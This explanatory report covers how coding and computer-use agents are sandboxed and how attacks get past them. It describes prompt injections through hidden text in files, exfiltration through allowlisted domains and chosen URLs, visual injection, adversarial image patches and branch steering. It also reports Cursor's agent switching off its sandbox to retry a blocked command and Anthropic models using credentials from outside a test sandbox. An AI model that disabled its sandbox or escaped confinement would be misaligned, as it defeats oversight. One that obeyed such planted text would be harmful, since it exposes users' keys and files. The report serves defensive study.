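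A company's endpoint detection software, which monitors each computer for signs of an attack, can detect that Cowork's virtual machine is running but can't inspect anything inside it. Cowork's cloud version has the same gap. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but these don't provide live monitoring. Stronger isolation can therefore make an attack harder to notice, and the builder has to replace the lost monitoring with records from inside the machine.

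If a required sandbox component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and by default runs commands without the sandbox. GitLab also runs a job when its sandbox can't start, and the job may finish normally with only a warning in its log. Both companies now let administrators block execution when the sandbox is unavailable. GitLab cautions that this setting can't guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own container image, because the project then controls the program that GitLab looks for.

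### Browsers inside coding tools

A sandbox around shell commands also does not restrict which files other parts of the product can open. In October 2026, the security firm Forever Security demonstrated this with the browsers built into five coding tools. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex and Claude Desktop* reports that all five broke a basic rule that ordinary browsers follow.

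In Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Claude Desktop, a local file could read the rest of the disk after the user clicked once. On the researchers' machine, the attack collected SSH keys and access tokens and sent them out. In Cursor, a web page could get the agent to run an attacker's command after the user approved with one keypress, though the attack didn't work every time. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command at first, but the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again. In GitHub Copilot, a page could display a false web address above a fake login form.

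Cursor fixed its flaw on October 1 and GitHub fixed Copilot's on October 13. Codex and VS Code had no fix as of October 29. Help Net Security doesn't list Claude Desktop's flaw as still open, but gives no date for a fix. Anthropic rejected Forever's July 23 report but accepted one that another firm, Noma Security, filed the next day.

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because their products ask users whether they trust a project before opening it. Forever's Gal Weizman replied that the tools are unusable without that trust, so everyone grants it. Weizman's argument is stronger, because a developer who trusts a project enough to run its code in a sandbox has not agreed to let a page in it read the entire disk. Following NVIDIA's advice to sandbox the whole development program and everything it starts would limit the damage, provided the sandbox also blocked reads outside the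 project.

Agents can also leave a weak sandbox without any attacker involved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* describes Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks required escaping it. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

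### What computer-use agents can borrow

Most of these protections work for a computer-use agent if its screen is inside the isolation boundary. Turning on Claude Code's command sandbox doesn't put the screen there, because Claude Code, like Cowork, controls the user's real desktop.

A disposable desktop in a virtual machine is the most direct solution. OpenAI rejected one for Codex because a coding agent needs the user's project and tools, but a browser agent collecting invoices needs little more than a browser and a login to the portal. If a malicious page takes control of the browser, there is little else on the computer to expose. Discarding the desktop also removes downloaded files and any software the attacker installed. NVIDIA recommends replacing long-lived sandboxes on a schedule because they accumulate credentials and private files.

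Renting the desktop from a provider moves some of the risk to the provider. Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper* (2026), based on tests of several large AI products, warns that a browser on an AI company's servers runs deep inside the data centre, so a compromised browser endangers the company's other systems. The lab considers updates and the browser's own sandbox insufficient there, and proposes removing unneeded browser features and isolating the browser while it runs. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to use isolated machines and to give separate environments to users who must not share data. For a browser, that should include separate profiles, because otherwise one customer's agent could be signed in with another customer's cookies.

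Mounted folders also work well for computer-use agents, which can reach files through an "Open" or "Upload" window as easily as coding agents can through a command. On the user's own desktop, that window may show the whole home folder. In a virtual machine with one mounted folder of invoices, it shows only the invoices and the machine's own files. If the agent has to save something, a second, writable folder for downloads lets the originals stay read-only.

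A separate browser profile keeps the user's logins away from the agent. Kohlbrenner, in the University of Washington's article, advises people not to trust browser agents with their logins. But the profile usually runs under the user's own account on the computer, so the browser can still open the user's files. A builder who wants to protect both logins and files needs a separate profile inside a separate account or machine.

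Isolating files and processes cannot prevent an agent from making a mistake with an action it is permitted to take. Suppose the browser agent is on the supplier's portal, in a disposable desktop with no other logins, and clicks a button that reorders last month's stock. The sandbox works as designed, because the click stays inside the virtual machine and the request goes to a site the user approved, but the user now owes the supplier for unwanted stock.

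Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has tried to add some of the missing judgement. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes AWS's open-source sandbox, a preview version for Macs, which checks an agent's actions against rules that take earlier actions into account. A rule might limit payments through a certain service to $100 a day, or block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file of customer data. These checks add to the code that must be trusted, and Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the rules.

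Such a cap is easy to enforce when the agent requests a payment through a command that includes the amount. A click on "Place order" doesn't include the amount, so the software would have to work out the price from the shop's page or from the web request that the click produces, and shops format these differently.

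## Restricting network traffic

The SSH key is readable by default, so Claude Code and Codex rely on network limits to keep it on the computer. These limits are a form of egress control, a rule enforced outside the agent on where data may go. Usually, the operating system blocks the command's direct access to the network, so its only way out is through a proxy, a program that passes on other programs' requests. The proxy refuses requests to any destination that isn't on its allowlist.

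### How a request reaches the proxy

Suppose the planted line in the invoice causes a code-execution agent to run a command that uploads the SSH key to `attacker.example`. Without a sandbox, the kernel allows the command to connect to that server.

In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no route to the internet. Its requests can only leave through a Unix socket connected to a proxy outside the sandbox, and each must specify the destination host. The proxy's allowlist starts empty, so Claude Code asks the user about each new host, unless an administrator has configured it to refuse without asking. If the user says no, the proxy doesn't forward the request, so the key isn't sent.

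The kernel can't make this decision alone because it has too little information. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which describes a similar design, points out that a connection request contains only a numeric address and a port, and that encryption usually hides the rest. Installing a package and uploading a stolen key both look like a connection to some address on port 443. The kernel therefore refuses every outside connection except the one to the proxy, and the proxy decides whether to allow each request.

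That rule has to apply to every program, but some programs could ignore the settings in OpenAI's first Windows prototype. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents in restricted environments, uses a firewall to reject all traffic from the agent's account that bypasses the proxy, including traffic from programs started by the agent's commands. Before each run, automatic tests check that numeric addresses, unusual ports and nested shells can't be used to evade the restrictions, and that permitted requests still work. Builders should run similar tests, because normal use doesn't reveal whether programs can bypass the proxy.

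Proxies also differ in how much of a request they can read. Claude Code's built-in proxy reads the hostname supplied by the command but doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code might exploit this through domain fronting, where it gives the proxy an approved hostname and then requests a different host inside the encrypted connection. This can work if one hosting service serves both hosts. A proxy that decrypts traffic can detect the mismatch. It can also check the full URL and content of the request, as the proxy in *AgentBouncer* does. But the sandbox then has to trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read every password sent through it.

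### Why neither limit works alone

If a sandbox restricted only files, the agent could still send out anything it can read. That includes the invoices, which file rules can't block because the agent has to read them to add them up.

If a sandbox restricted only the network, an attacker could use a sandboxed command to add another command to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that run when the user opens a terminal. The next terminal would run the added command outside the sandbox, with the user's normal network access. Anthropic advises checking whether each exception to the file restrictions undoes the network restrictions, and vice versa, because a single writable folder, broad domain or command excluded from the sandbox can be enough.

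### Files that left through an approved address

Cowork had both limits when it launched in January 2026. Two days later, the security firm PromptArmor showed how an attacker could still steal files from it.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack in which a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a Word file found online. The file is disguised as a "skill", a set of instructions for a particular kind of task, but it also contains hidden instructions in white one-point type on a white background. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the documents with the skill, Claude reads the hidden text and runs a command that uploads the largest file it can find to `api.anthropic.com`.

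The proxy let the upload through because that address was on the allowlist, which must include Anthropic's servers for Cowork to work. But the hidden text also supplied the attacker's API key, a code that identifies the customer account a request belongs to. The servers therefore stored the file in the attacker's account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. The file contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything.

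PromptArmor used Claude Haiku for this demonstration, but it also used a malicious integration guide to get the stronger Opus 4.5 to upload customer records by the same route. A better model might have refused more often, but the proxy would have allowed the request from any model.

Anthropic had known about the route for months. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes the same trick in the code tool of Claude's chat product, where an attacker could steal up to 30 MB per file. The blog's author, Johann Rehberger, reported it on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that this had been a mistake. Rehberger suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

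Anthropic eventually made a similar repair, putting a second proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine to intercept traffic to `api.anthropic.com`. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content themselves. The check has to happen inside the machine because requests from Cowork look the same to the servers as requests from any other customer. However, the proxy runs on the same machine as the code it restricts, so code that took full control of the machine might be able to bypass it.

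Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function that anyone can reach at that domain. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations, but allowing `api.anthropic.com` so that Cowork could call its model also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

Other companies have made the same mistake. Willison collects several cases:

- The email app Superhuman allowed images from `docs.google.com`. Google Forms runs on that domain and records data sent to it in a web address, so a planted email could submit the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's form.
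- The browser tool in Google's coding product Antigravity came with an allowlist that included `webhook.site`, where anyone can set up a page that logs incoming requests.
- Salesforce's agent product still trusted a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers bought it and received customer data.

A long list of allowed domains is hard to check for functions that an attacker could misuse. The list in *Permission Denied* has 205 domains, including an address where the monitoring company Datadog receives log data. Anyone with a Datadog account might be able to collect stolen data there. For a domain that the agent needs, a narrower check is often possible. In the cloud version of Claude Code, a proxy handles all exchanges with GitHub and checks, for example, that the agent pushes code only to the branch the user configured.

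### Why the allowlist weakens for a browser agent

Coding tasks usually need the same few package registries and code hosts, so *Permission Denied* can use one fixed allowlist for every task. An allowlist also suits the invoice task, because the browser agent needs only the supplier's portal and the hosts that serve parts of its pages.

But an agent asked to find a cheaper supplier has to visit shops that neither the user nor the builder could have named in advance. Asking the user about each one would bring back the many requests that made Claude Code's early users less attentive. A list of well-known sites doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that many such sites have links that redirect the visitor elsewhere.

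Trail of Bits' threat model also allows for a leak in which the web address itself contains the secret. Suppose the agent has seen the login code 482913 in the user's email, and a malicious page contains an instruction to open `https://attacker.example/collect?data=482913`. If the agent opens that address, the attacker can read the code in the server's log.

The user may see no sign of this, because an application can request an address in the background to load an image or preview a link. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested automatic link previews and found that planted instructions caused an unwanted request about 89% of the time. Checks on the assistant's written answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. Splitting the secret across several requests made the attack much less reliable, but it can defeat a filter that checks each request separately.

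### Allowing only addresses that are already public

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that when the model behind Google Chrome's agent generates a web address, a deterministic check restricts it to known, public addresses. The check applies fixed rules, so persuasive text on a page can't create an exception. Chrome separately limits which sites the agent may read or act on.

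OpenAI has published a fuller account of a similar rule. It runs a crawler, a program that explores the public web as a search engine does, with no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent automatically fetches an address, the software checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If it has, the agent may open it. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. The address ending in `482913` would fail this check because the crawler is very unlikely to have recorded it. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the same mechanism applies to page visits in Atlas, the company's browser.

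The rule works better for public articles than for private accounts. Public crawlers cannot sign in to the supplier's portal, so the address of the user's own invoice would look as suspicious as the attacker's address.

Anthropic's chat product let its page-fetching tool open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. The one exception was for links on pages the tool had already fetched, and Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited it. On his site, Paul told Claude that it had to identify its user by browsing an alphabetical directory one letter at a time. Claude followed the links, and the sequence of pages it opened revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

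### What a choice of address can carry

Paul's attack worked without the model composing any addresses. Radware's *ZombieAgent* had bypassed an earlier ChatGPT rule in the same way. That rule let the model open addresses only exactly as given, so *ZombieAgent* supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit.

If an agent picks one of *k* addresses and the attacker can see which, the choice can carry up to log₂ *k* bits of data. With 1,024 permitted addresses, that is 10 bits per visit. Two visits are enough to leak a six-digit code, which has a million possible values and so needs log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9, bits.

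The attacker could number 1,000 of the pages from 000 to 999 and tell the agent to open the page matching the first three digits of the code, then the page matching the last three. For the code 482913, the agent would open page 482 and then page 913. Both addresses can be public, harmless and years old.

An attacker needs to get those pages into the crawler's records, but this is not very hard. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that a fairly large blog probably already has the 36 indexed pages needed to spell out letters and digits, and that an attacker could use thousands. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its own paper.

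Embrace The Red proposes stopping the agent from requesting the same address twice in a session. This would disrupt an attack that uses 36 pages to spell out a long message, since most messages repeat letters. It would rarely protect the login code, because only 1,000 of the million possible codes have identical halves.

An agent can cause a leak of this kind without obeying an instruction to reveal anything. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) placed a link to their own site on a page that an agent would read during research. The site offered four references on different subjects, and the agent opened the one most relevant to its task. When the agent responded, its choice correctly revealed what it was looking for 93.8% of the time. By offering narrower choices at each step, the researchers reconstructed the concepts in users' questions with an average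 F1 score of 0.89, where 1 means finding every concept and adding no false ones. Four existing defences changed the score by less than 0.03. The method can reveal what a user is asking about, such as a medical condition, but it can't extract a password that has no bearing on the agent's choices.

The proposed remedy is for the agent to fetch a fixed number of pages, chosen independently of the user's secrets, and then select what it needs from the local copies. This cut the score from 0.89 to 0.39, a large improvement, but the attacker can still learn something.

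OpenAI offers a stricter version of this idea in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits browsing to stored copies of pages. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that no live browsing request then leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker's site can't see which page the agent chose. This greatly limits what a browser agent can do, because a stored copy of the supplier's portal wouldn't contain this month's invoices and the agent couldn't use it to place an order. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting turns off agent mode altogether, and data may still escape through connected apps.

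An agent that works on live sites can also send data without choosing an address. After legitimately opening a shop's page, it can type the login code into a search box or a product review, and a rule about model-generated addresses doesn't cover that text.

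## Treating the screen as untrusted input

In most of the attacks so far, the agent received the planted line as text. Suppose instead that the supplier's portal displays the invoice as a scanned page, next to an advert and a comment from another customer. The browser agent takes a screenshot, and the model receives all of this, along with the portal's buttons, as a single image. If the agent controls a whole desktop, the image may also include a notification from the user's mail program. Nothing in the image reliably shows who wrote each part, because an advertiser can draw a box that looks exactly like a system warning.

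The browser tracks which frame and origin supplied each part of the page. Software that assembles a text prompt can pass that information to the model, but a screenshot omits it. *SnapGuard* (2026), which presents a detector for malicious screenshots, attributes these attacks to the agent's inability to tell ordinary page content from planted visual instructions.

Filters also have trouble with this mixture. A filter that checks only the page's text will miss an instruction drawn inside a picture, while one that checks only the screenshot may catch the instruction but not the address a button links to.

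### Four kinds of misleading content

Visual prompt injection delivers malicious instructions to an agent through the screen. In the simplest kind, a pop-up, email or chat message contains a readable instruction to do something the user never asked for. Anyone watching the screen would probably notice it, but people often delegate a task so that they don't have to watch.

Deceptive interface elements can mislead an agent without addressing it. Websites used them on people long before agents existed. Examples include false download buttons, adverts that imitate the next step of a task, and countdowns that create pressure. *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,407 web scenarios, 497 of them deceptive. It cites an experiment by Cuvin and colleagues in which such elements deceived agents 70% of the time and people 31% of the time.

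Some injected text, such as fine print or pale letters on a pale background, works because people overlook it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong et al., 2026) mentions faint text that the AI browser Comet read from screenshots, and instructions that appear only when software shrinks an image before passing it to the model. Even an attentive user can't see the instructions in the shrunken image.

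An attacker can also optimise an image patch against a particular model. The attacker runs a copy of the model, calculates which small changes to the pixels make the desired output more likely, applies them, and repeats this many times. The patch exploits how that model processes images, so it needs no words and may look to a person like an ordinary product photo.

### Readable instructions in VPI-Bench

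*VPI-BENCH* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested readable instructions in 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. Each case gave the agent a harmless task, such as summarising the day's news, and displayed a malicious one in a pop-up, message or email. About 72% of the cases required access to the computer's files or commands, and the rest required only a browser.

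The computer-use agents ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 in Anthropic's framework. The browser agents ran on GPT-5, GPT-4o, Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. The highest attack success rate on any single platform, meaning the share of cases in which the agent completed the malicious task, was 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser agents. However, Sonnet 3.5 completed none of the attacks on the BBC page.

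The two groups faced different cases, and Anthropic's framework included extra defences, so these figures don't show that browser agents are inherently weaker. On Amazon, Sonnet 3.7, which was in both groups, completed every attack as a browser agent and 32% as a computer-use agent. On Messenger, it completed 17% as a browser agent and 46% as a computer-use agent.

All these models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the finding that the user's task affects them is likely to last longer. When Cao and colleagues asked an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro to reply to emails, it attempted the malicious task in 97% of cases, compared with 17% when they asked it to summarise the emails. An instruction to send something presumably looks more plausible when the user's task already involves sending. Adding a warning to the agent's standing instructions had no significant overall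 effect.

### MIRAGE and the limits of optimised images

*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma et al., 2026) studied an attacker with much less control over the page, an advertiser or merchant on an honest website who can supply one picture, about 300 pixels square, but can't change the page's code. For each of 163 tasks on real websites, the researchers generated a picture meant to make the agent choose a particular wrong action. An agent asked to add a series to a watchlist might instead click a button in an advert.

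The method requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the researchers built their images using open models. They used SeeAct, a framework for web agents, with LLaVA-1.6, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, Phi-4 Multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The agent chose both the attacker's action and the attacker's button in 70% to 97% of tasks, depending on the model. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, chose the attacker's action in 98.5% of tasks when it ran on the same Qwen model.

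The images were much less effective against models they were not made for. They succeeded in 8.4% of tasks on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rates were similar when an image made for one open model was used against another. On GPT-5.4, simply writing the instruction in the same space worked more often, in 13.5% of tasks. *MIRAGE* therefore provides strong evidence about agents that run a known open model, but little about a closed model whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

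The evidence that people won't notice *MIRAGE* images is also limited. Thirty participants compared pairs of screenshots and picked the *MIRAGE* image as the malicious one in only 22 of 300 comparisons. But the other image in each pair contained a rival attack that was usually more conspicuous, so the study doesn't establish how many people would notice a *MIRAGE* image by itself.

### AgentHijack: from output to damage

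*MIRAGE* measured which action the agent chose. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) went further and tested whether attacks changed anything on the computer. Its image patches were designed to make a computer-use agent open a terminal and run a malicious command. One command copied the user's SSH private key into a folder for the attacker, and another stopped a VPN service.

The researchers combined 15 malicious goals, two web pages and four harmless tasks into 120 cases, and ran each case on five open models, for 600 in all. They used three measures:

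- **T-ASR** is the share of cases in which the model's output contained the complete target command.
- **TAPR** is the share in which the parser, the part of the harness that turns the model's output into actions, recognised the target action.
- **E2E-ASR** is the share in which the final state of the computer showed the intended damage, such as a copied key.

The results were 84.5% (507 cases) at the model's output, 47.0% (282) at the parser and 20.3% (122) at the point of damage. So 225 cases dropped out between the output and the parser, and another 160 between the parser and the damage.

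| Model (120 cases each) | Output contained the command | Parser recognised the action | Damage occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 107 | 80 | 67 |
| Aguvis-7B | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85 | 52 | 17 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 95 | 60 | 8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 120 | 30 | 0 |
| All five | 507 | 282 | 122 |

UI-TARS produced the command in every case but never did any damage. Measuring only its output would make it look like the most vulnerable of the five, even though it would be rated safe on damage alone.

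Most of the failures were execution errors. Some models surrounded the command with explanations or garbled it, so the parser rejected it. Others typed into the wrong window or carried out the steps in the wrong order. A more capable agent might make fewer of these mistakes, so builders shouldn't count them as protection. In one successful run, the agent copied the target file and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for. A user who checked only whether the program was installed would have noticed nothing wrong.

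The test conditions also favoured the attack. Every harmless task already required a terminal, and Liu and colleagues optimised each patch against the model they then attacked. They tested no closed models. In a separate check, a patch worked in 11 of 12 attempts at the spot it was made for but in none of 96 attempts at nearby spots.

Attackers may be able to overcome that last weakness. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised each image across many rearranged versions of a page, so that it would still work beside different products or in a different position. Over 2,250 tasks, the browser carried out the attacker's action 91.9% of the time on average, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier method. This attack also relied on access to an open model's weights.

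### Does page structure help?

A browser agent that reads only the accessibility tree avoids optimised images, but it can't read a scanned invoice and still receives any instructions planted in the page's text.

Many agents combine page structure with screenshots. Using Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues compared an agent that saw only screenshots with one that also received a list of the page's interactive elements. The test pop-ups used ordinary wording, such as a notice that the user's session had expired, but their buttons led to a fake sign-in page, a permission request or a malicious download. With no defence, the screenshot-only agent took the harmful step in 92.0% of runs, and the agent with the list did so in 89.3%.

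The list made so little difference partly because it gave each element's role and label but not its destination, and the attacker had written the label. Han and colleagues point out that even with an accurate list, a model may rely on the screenshot to choose between similar elements, such as two products in a shop. Page structure is more useful to the software that checks clicks, because that software can read a button's destination from the page's code.

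These pop-ups also transferred well to other models. Pages refined against Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded in 84% to 95% of runs, on average, on two other open models. *MIRAGE*'s images rarely transferred, perhaps because they depended on one model's weights, while a false sign-in notice depends on the meaning of its text. For an agent that runs on a closed model, readable instructions and deceptive buttons are probably a more pressing danger than such images.

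### When the page changes before the click

An agent can read a screenshot correctly and still click the wrong thing, because the page may change while the model is deciding. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between screenshot and action in ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds, and the longest was over 13 seconds. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the agent checks one state of the screen and acts on another. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) identifies the same fault in a case of clickjacking, in which a page diverts a click to something the person or agent did not mean to click.

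An agent can click the wrong thing even when no attacker is involved. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give the example of an advert on the Forbes homepage that loads late and can cover the spot the agent is about to click. They tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. Seven of the agents clicked the wrong thing whenever the layout changed, because they aimed at screen coordinates. The other three selected an element of the page, so the click either followed that element or failed if it had disappeared.

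All ten failed when the element stayed in place but its meaning changed. In one test, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The agent saw a price of $500 and decided to buy, but the price rose to $700 before the agent clicked. Selecting the "Buy" button as an element doesn't help, because it is still the right button.

The obvious remedy is to check the page again just before the click. Jiang and colleagues added software to one agent that records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model is deciding, and cancels the action if it finds any. The agent failed in all 14 cases without this software, but in none with it over ten runs of each case. About 0.13 seconds still passed between the check and the click. The main drawback is that harmless changes, such as an advert refreshing, can also stop the agent.

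Xu instead compared pixels around the click target and across the rest of the screen. This stopped all 180 attacks in which a window or notification appeared after the screenshot, with no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. It almost always failed when the attacker placed a transparent layer over the web page, because the two screenshots looked identical. Xu's attacker could already run programs in the user's session, which is a much stronger position than controlling only a website. Still, the results suggest that a desktop agent needs both kinds of check, because software that monitors only the web page can't detect another program's window covering it.

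A narrower check, like the one in OpenAI's parcel exercise, covers only one permitted control. It causes fewer needless stops than cancelling after any change, but somebody has to know in advance which control the agent will need.

### Filters, crops and destinations

Re-checking can't detect a button that was deceptive from the start, because nothing changes between the screenshot and the click. Several filters in the study by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues stopped nearly all of VPI-Bench's pop-ups, which state the malicious task openly, but most of those filters barely affected the pop-ups with ordinary wording.

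*SnapGuard* initially looked like an exception, cutting successful attacks to 24.3% of runs for the screenshot-only agent and 15.9% for the agent with the element list. But nearly all its alarms came from a measure of the image's visual complexity, which the test pages' plain borders and sparse layouts happened to trigger. When the researchers ran an adaptive attack, revising each pop-up up to ten times in response to the filter's feedback, success rose to 78.3% and 80.6%.

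They also retrained another filter, WARD, on their own attack pages. It stopped all the original attacks, but it also flagged 38.9% of comparable harmless pop-ups for the screenshot-only agent and 76.7% for the other agent. These tests used only small open models, so the exact attack rates may not apply to the leading commercial agents. The filters' difficulty extends beyond these models, because a real sign-in notice and a fake one can look exactly the same.

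Another approach is to judge the proposed click instead of the whole page. Zhang, Hua and colleagues trained a second model to check the screenshot, the user's task and the point the agent chose to click, and to allow only clicks it considers legitimate. On 200 test tasks, an agent running UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell for a deception in 23.5% of tasks without the checker and 1.5% with it, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 43.5% to 58%. A smaller checker prevented every deception but reduced completed tasks to 35.5%. The deceptive pages didn't adapt to the checker, so the defense would probably do worse against a determined attacker.

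A checker that receives the whole screenshot also receives whatever misled the agent. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) proposes giving it only a crop of the click target and, separately, the agent's stated reason for the click. The checker compares both with examples collected for that deployment. Cropping should help when the agent mistakes "Delete" for "Download", but it can do little about a "Continue" button, which looks the same wherever it leads. Xu adds that somebody has to build and maintain the examples. That is feasible for an agent that always collects invoices from one portal, but much harder for one that visits unfamiliar shops.

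For the invoice agent, a button's destination is a better test than its appearance. If the portal shows a session-expired notice, ordinary software can check whether the notice's button leads to the supplier's own sign-in host. This check doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so the notice's wording and design can't influence it. But a script on the page may choose the destination only after the click, so the software must also apply the check to the request the browser then sends.

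Checks on clicks don't protect a computer-use agent that has been led to open a terminal. Liu and colleagues recommend a separate gate for terminal commands, file copying and settings changes, along with sandboxing or extra confirmation. Even with these measures, the page can still influence what the agent decides to do next. Masking untrusted regions or planning before the model sees the page are meant to prevent that.

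## Keeping page content from steering the plan

A more reliable way to stop a page from influencing an agent's decisions is to keep the page's content away from the planner, the model that decides what the agent does next. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed a design in which the planner never sees untrusted data, while a second model reads that data but can't use any tools. In CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that extends this idea, the planner turns the user's request into a program before either model has read anything untrusted. Ordinary software then runs the program and calls the second model wherever the program needs it.

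This design works for the invoice total when the invoices are files. The planner only needs to be told that one function lists files, another opens them, and the reader can return an amount as a number. It then writes a loop that gets each amount and adds it to the total. The planted line about forwarding mail may mislead the reader, but the reader can only return a number and the program has no step that sends mail, so the line can at most change the total.

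The design therefore provides control-flow integrity, meaning the planner alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. It doesn't prevent outcome manipulation, such as the wrong total in this example.

Screens make the separation much harder. A planner can call a file-reading function without seeing the file, because the function's inputs and outputs are specified in advance. Planning a click requires information about the current screen, such as whether a browser is open, whether a cookie notice covers the page, and where the button is. Most computer-use agents get this information by checking the screen after every action, which exposes the planner to everything on it.

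Suppose a user asks an agent to find a box of printer paper that costs under $30 and has no reviews complaining about jams, and to put it in the basket. One review contains an instruction for AI assistants to add a $100 gift card first. Researchers and browser makers have found several ways to handle such a task, which differ mainly in how much of the page's content reaches the planner.

### Writing every branch in advance

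In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (January 2026), Foerster and colleagues keep the planner from seeing the screen and have it write a branch for each situation the agent might meet. For the printer paper, the plan might first have the reader, here a vision model, describe the screen. A second call compares that description with a prediction, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. If the result is OK, the program takes the branch for cookie notices, in which the reader returns the coordinates of the "Accept" button and the program clicks there. Other branches cover a missing search box or a click that had no effect.

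These plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents whose tools have known formats. Roughly half the steps are fallbacks that go unused in a given run.

A malicious review on a web page can't add a step to the plan, however persuasive it is, because the planner finishes the plan before the agent opens the page. This holds as long as the attacker can't tamper with the planner or the user's request.

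But an attacker can still influence which branch the program takes and where it clicks. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advert, because almost any browsing plan would look for one. The reader returned the fake notice's position, and the agent clicked there and landed on the attacker's site.

The researchers then added models to check the reader. One compared the reader's answers with the page's structure and flagged six of ten attacks that used ordinary Google adverts. A stricter version, which also checked the screenshot, flagged five of ten attacks that used adverts with their own HTML. The first version raised false alarms on four of 17 harmless tasks and the stricter one on three. An optimised image got past both.

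The damage branch steering can do depends on the plan. One wrong answer from the reader is enough to send the agent to another site. An unwanted payment requires a plan that already includes a payment and at least two wrong answers that fit together. In the printer paper task, the attacker might get the wrong item into the basket but couldn't make the agent search the user's mail.

Agents complete far fewer tasks with a fixed plan. Foerster and colleagues report retaining up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. The fixed-plan version completed 62 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. It completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The 57% figure assumes that somebody can tell which attempt worked, and five attempts at a purchase could place five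 orders. However, the undefended agent might not complete all 109 tasks a second time, so the comparison somewhat overstates the loss.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weaker agent, lost much less performance with a fixed plan, probably because a stronger model did the planning. It completed 60 of 339 tasks without the defense and 51 on the first attempt with it.

A separate test supports the lower estimate for strong models. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and GitLab. Undefended agents completed 55.12% of the tasks, while agents with a fixed plan for the whole task completed 13.17%, about a quarter as many.

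### Limiting what each branch can do

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks still succeed when only the planner is isolated. In 74 attack cases, the harmful action went through 94.4% of the time with a standard agent and 89.5% with the planner-reader design. Most of these attacks changed a value or destination within an action the user had requested, so a fixed list of actions did little to stop them.

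Their remedy, COBRA, has the planner attach limits to each branch before the agent sees any page. For the printer paper, the limits might allow only the shop's own address, only the add-to-basket operation, and a quantity of one. A proxy then checks the web request that each click produces. The product number isn't available when the planner sets these limits, so COBRA accepts such a value only from the user or a source that the plan authorises.

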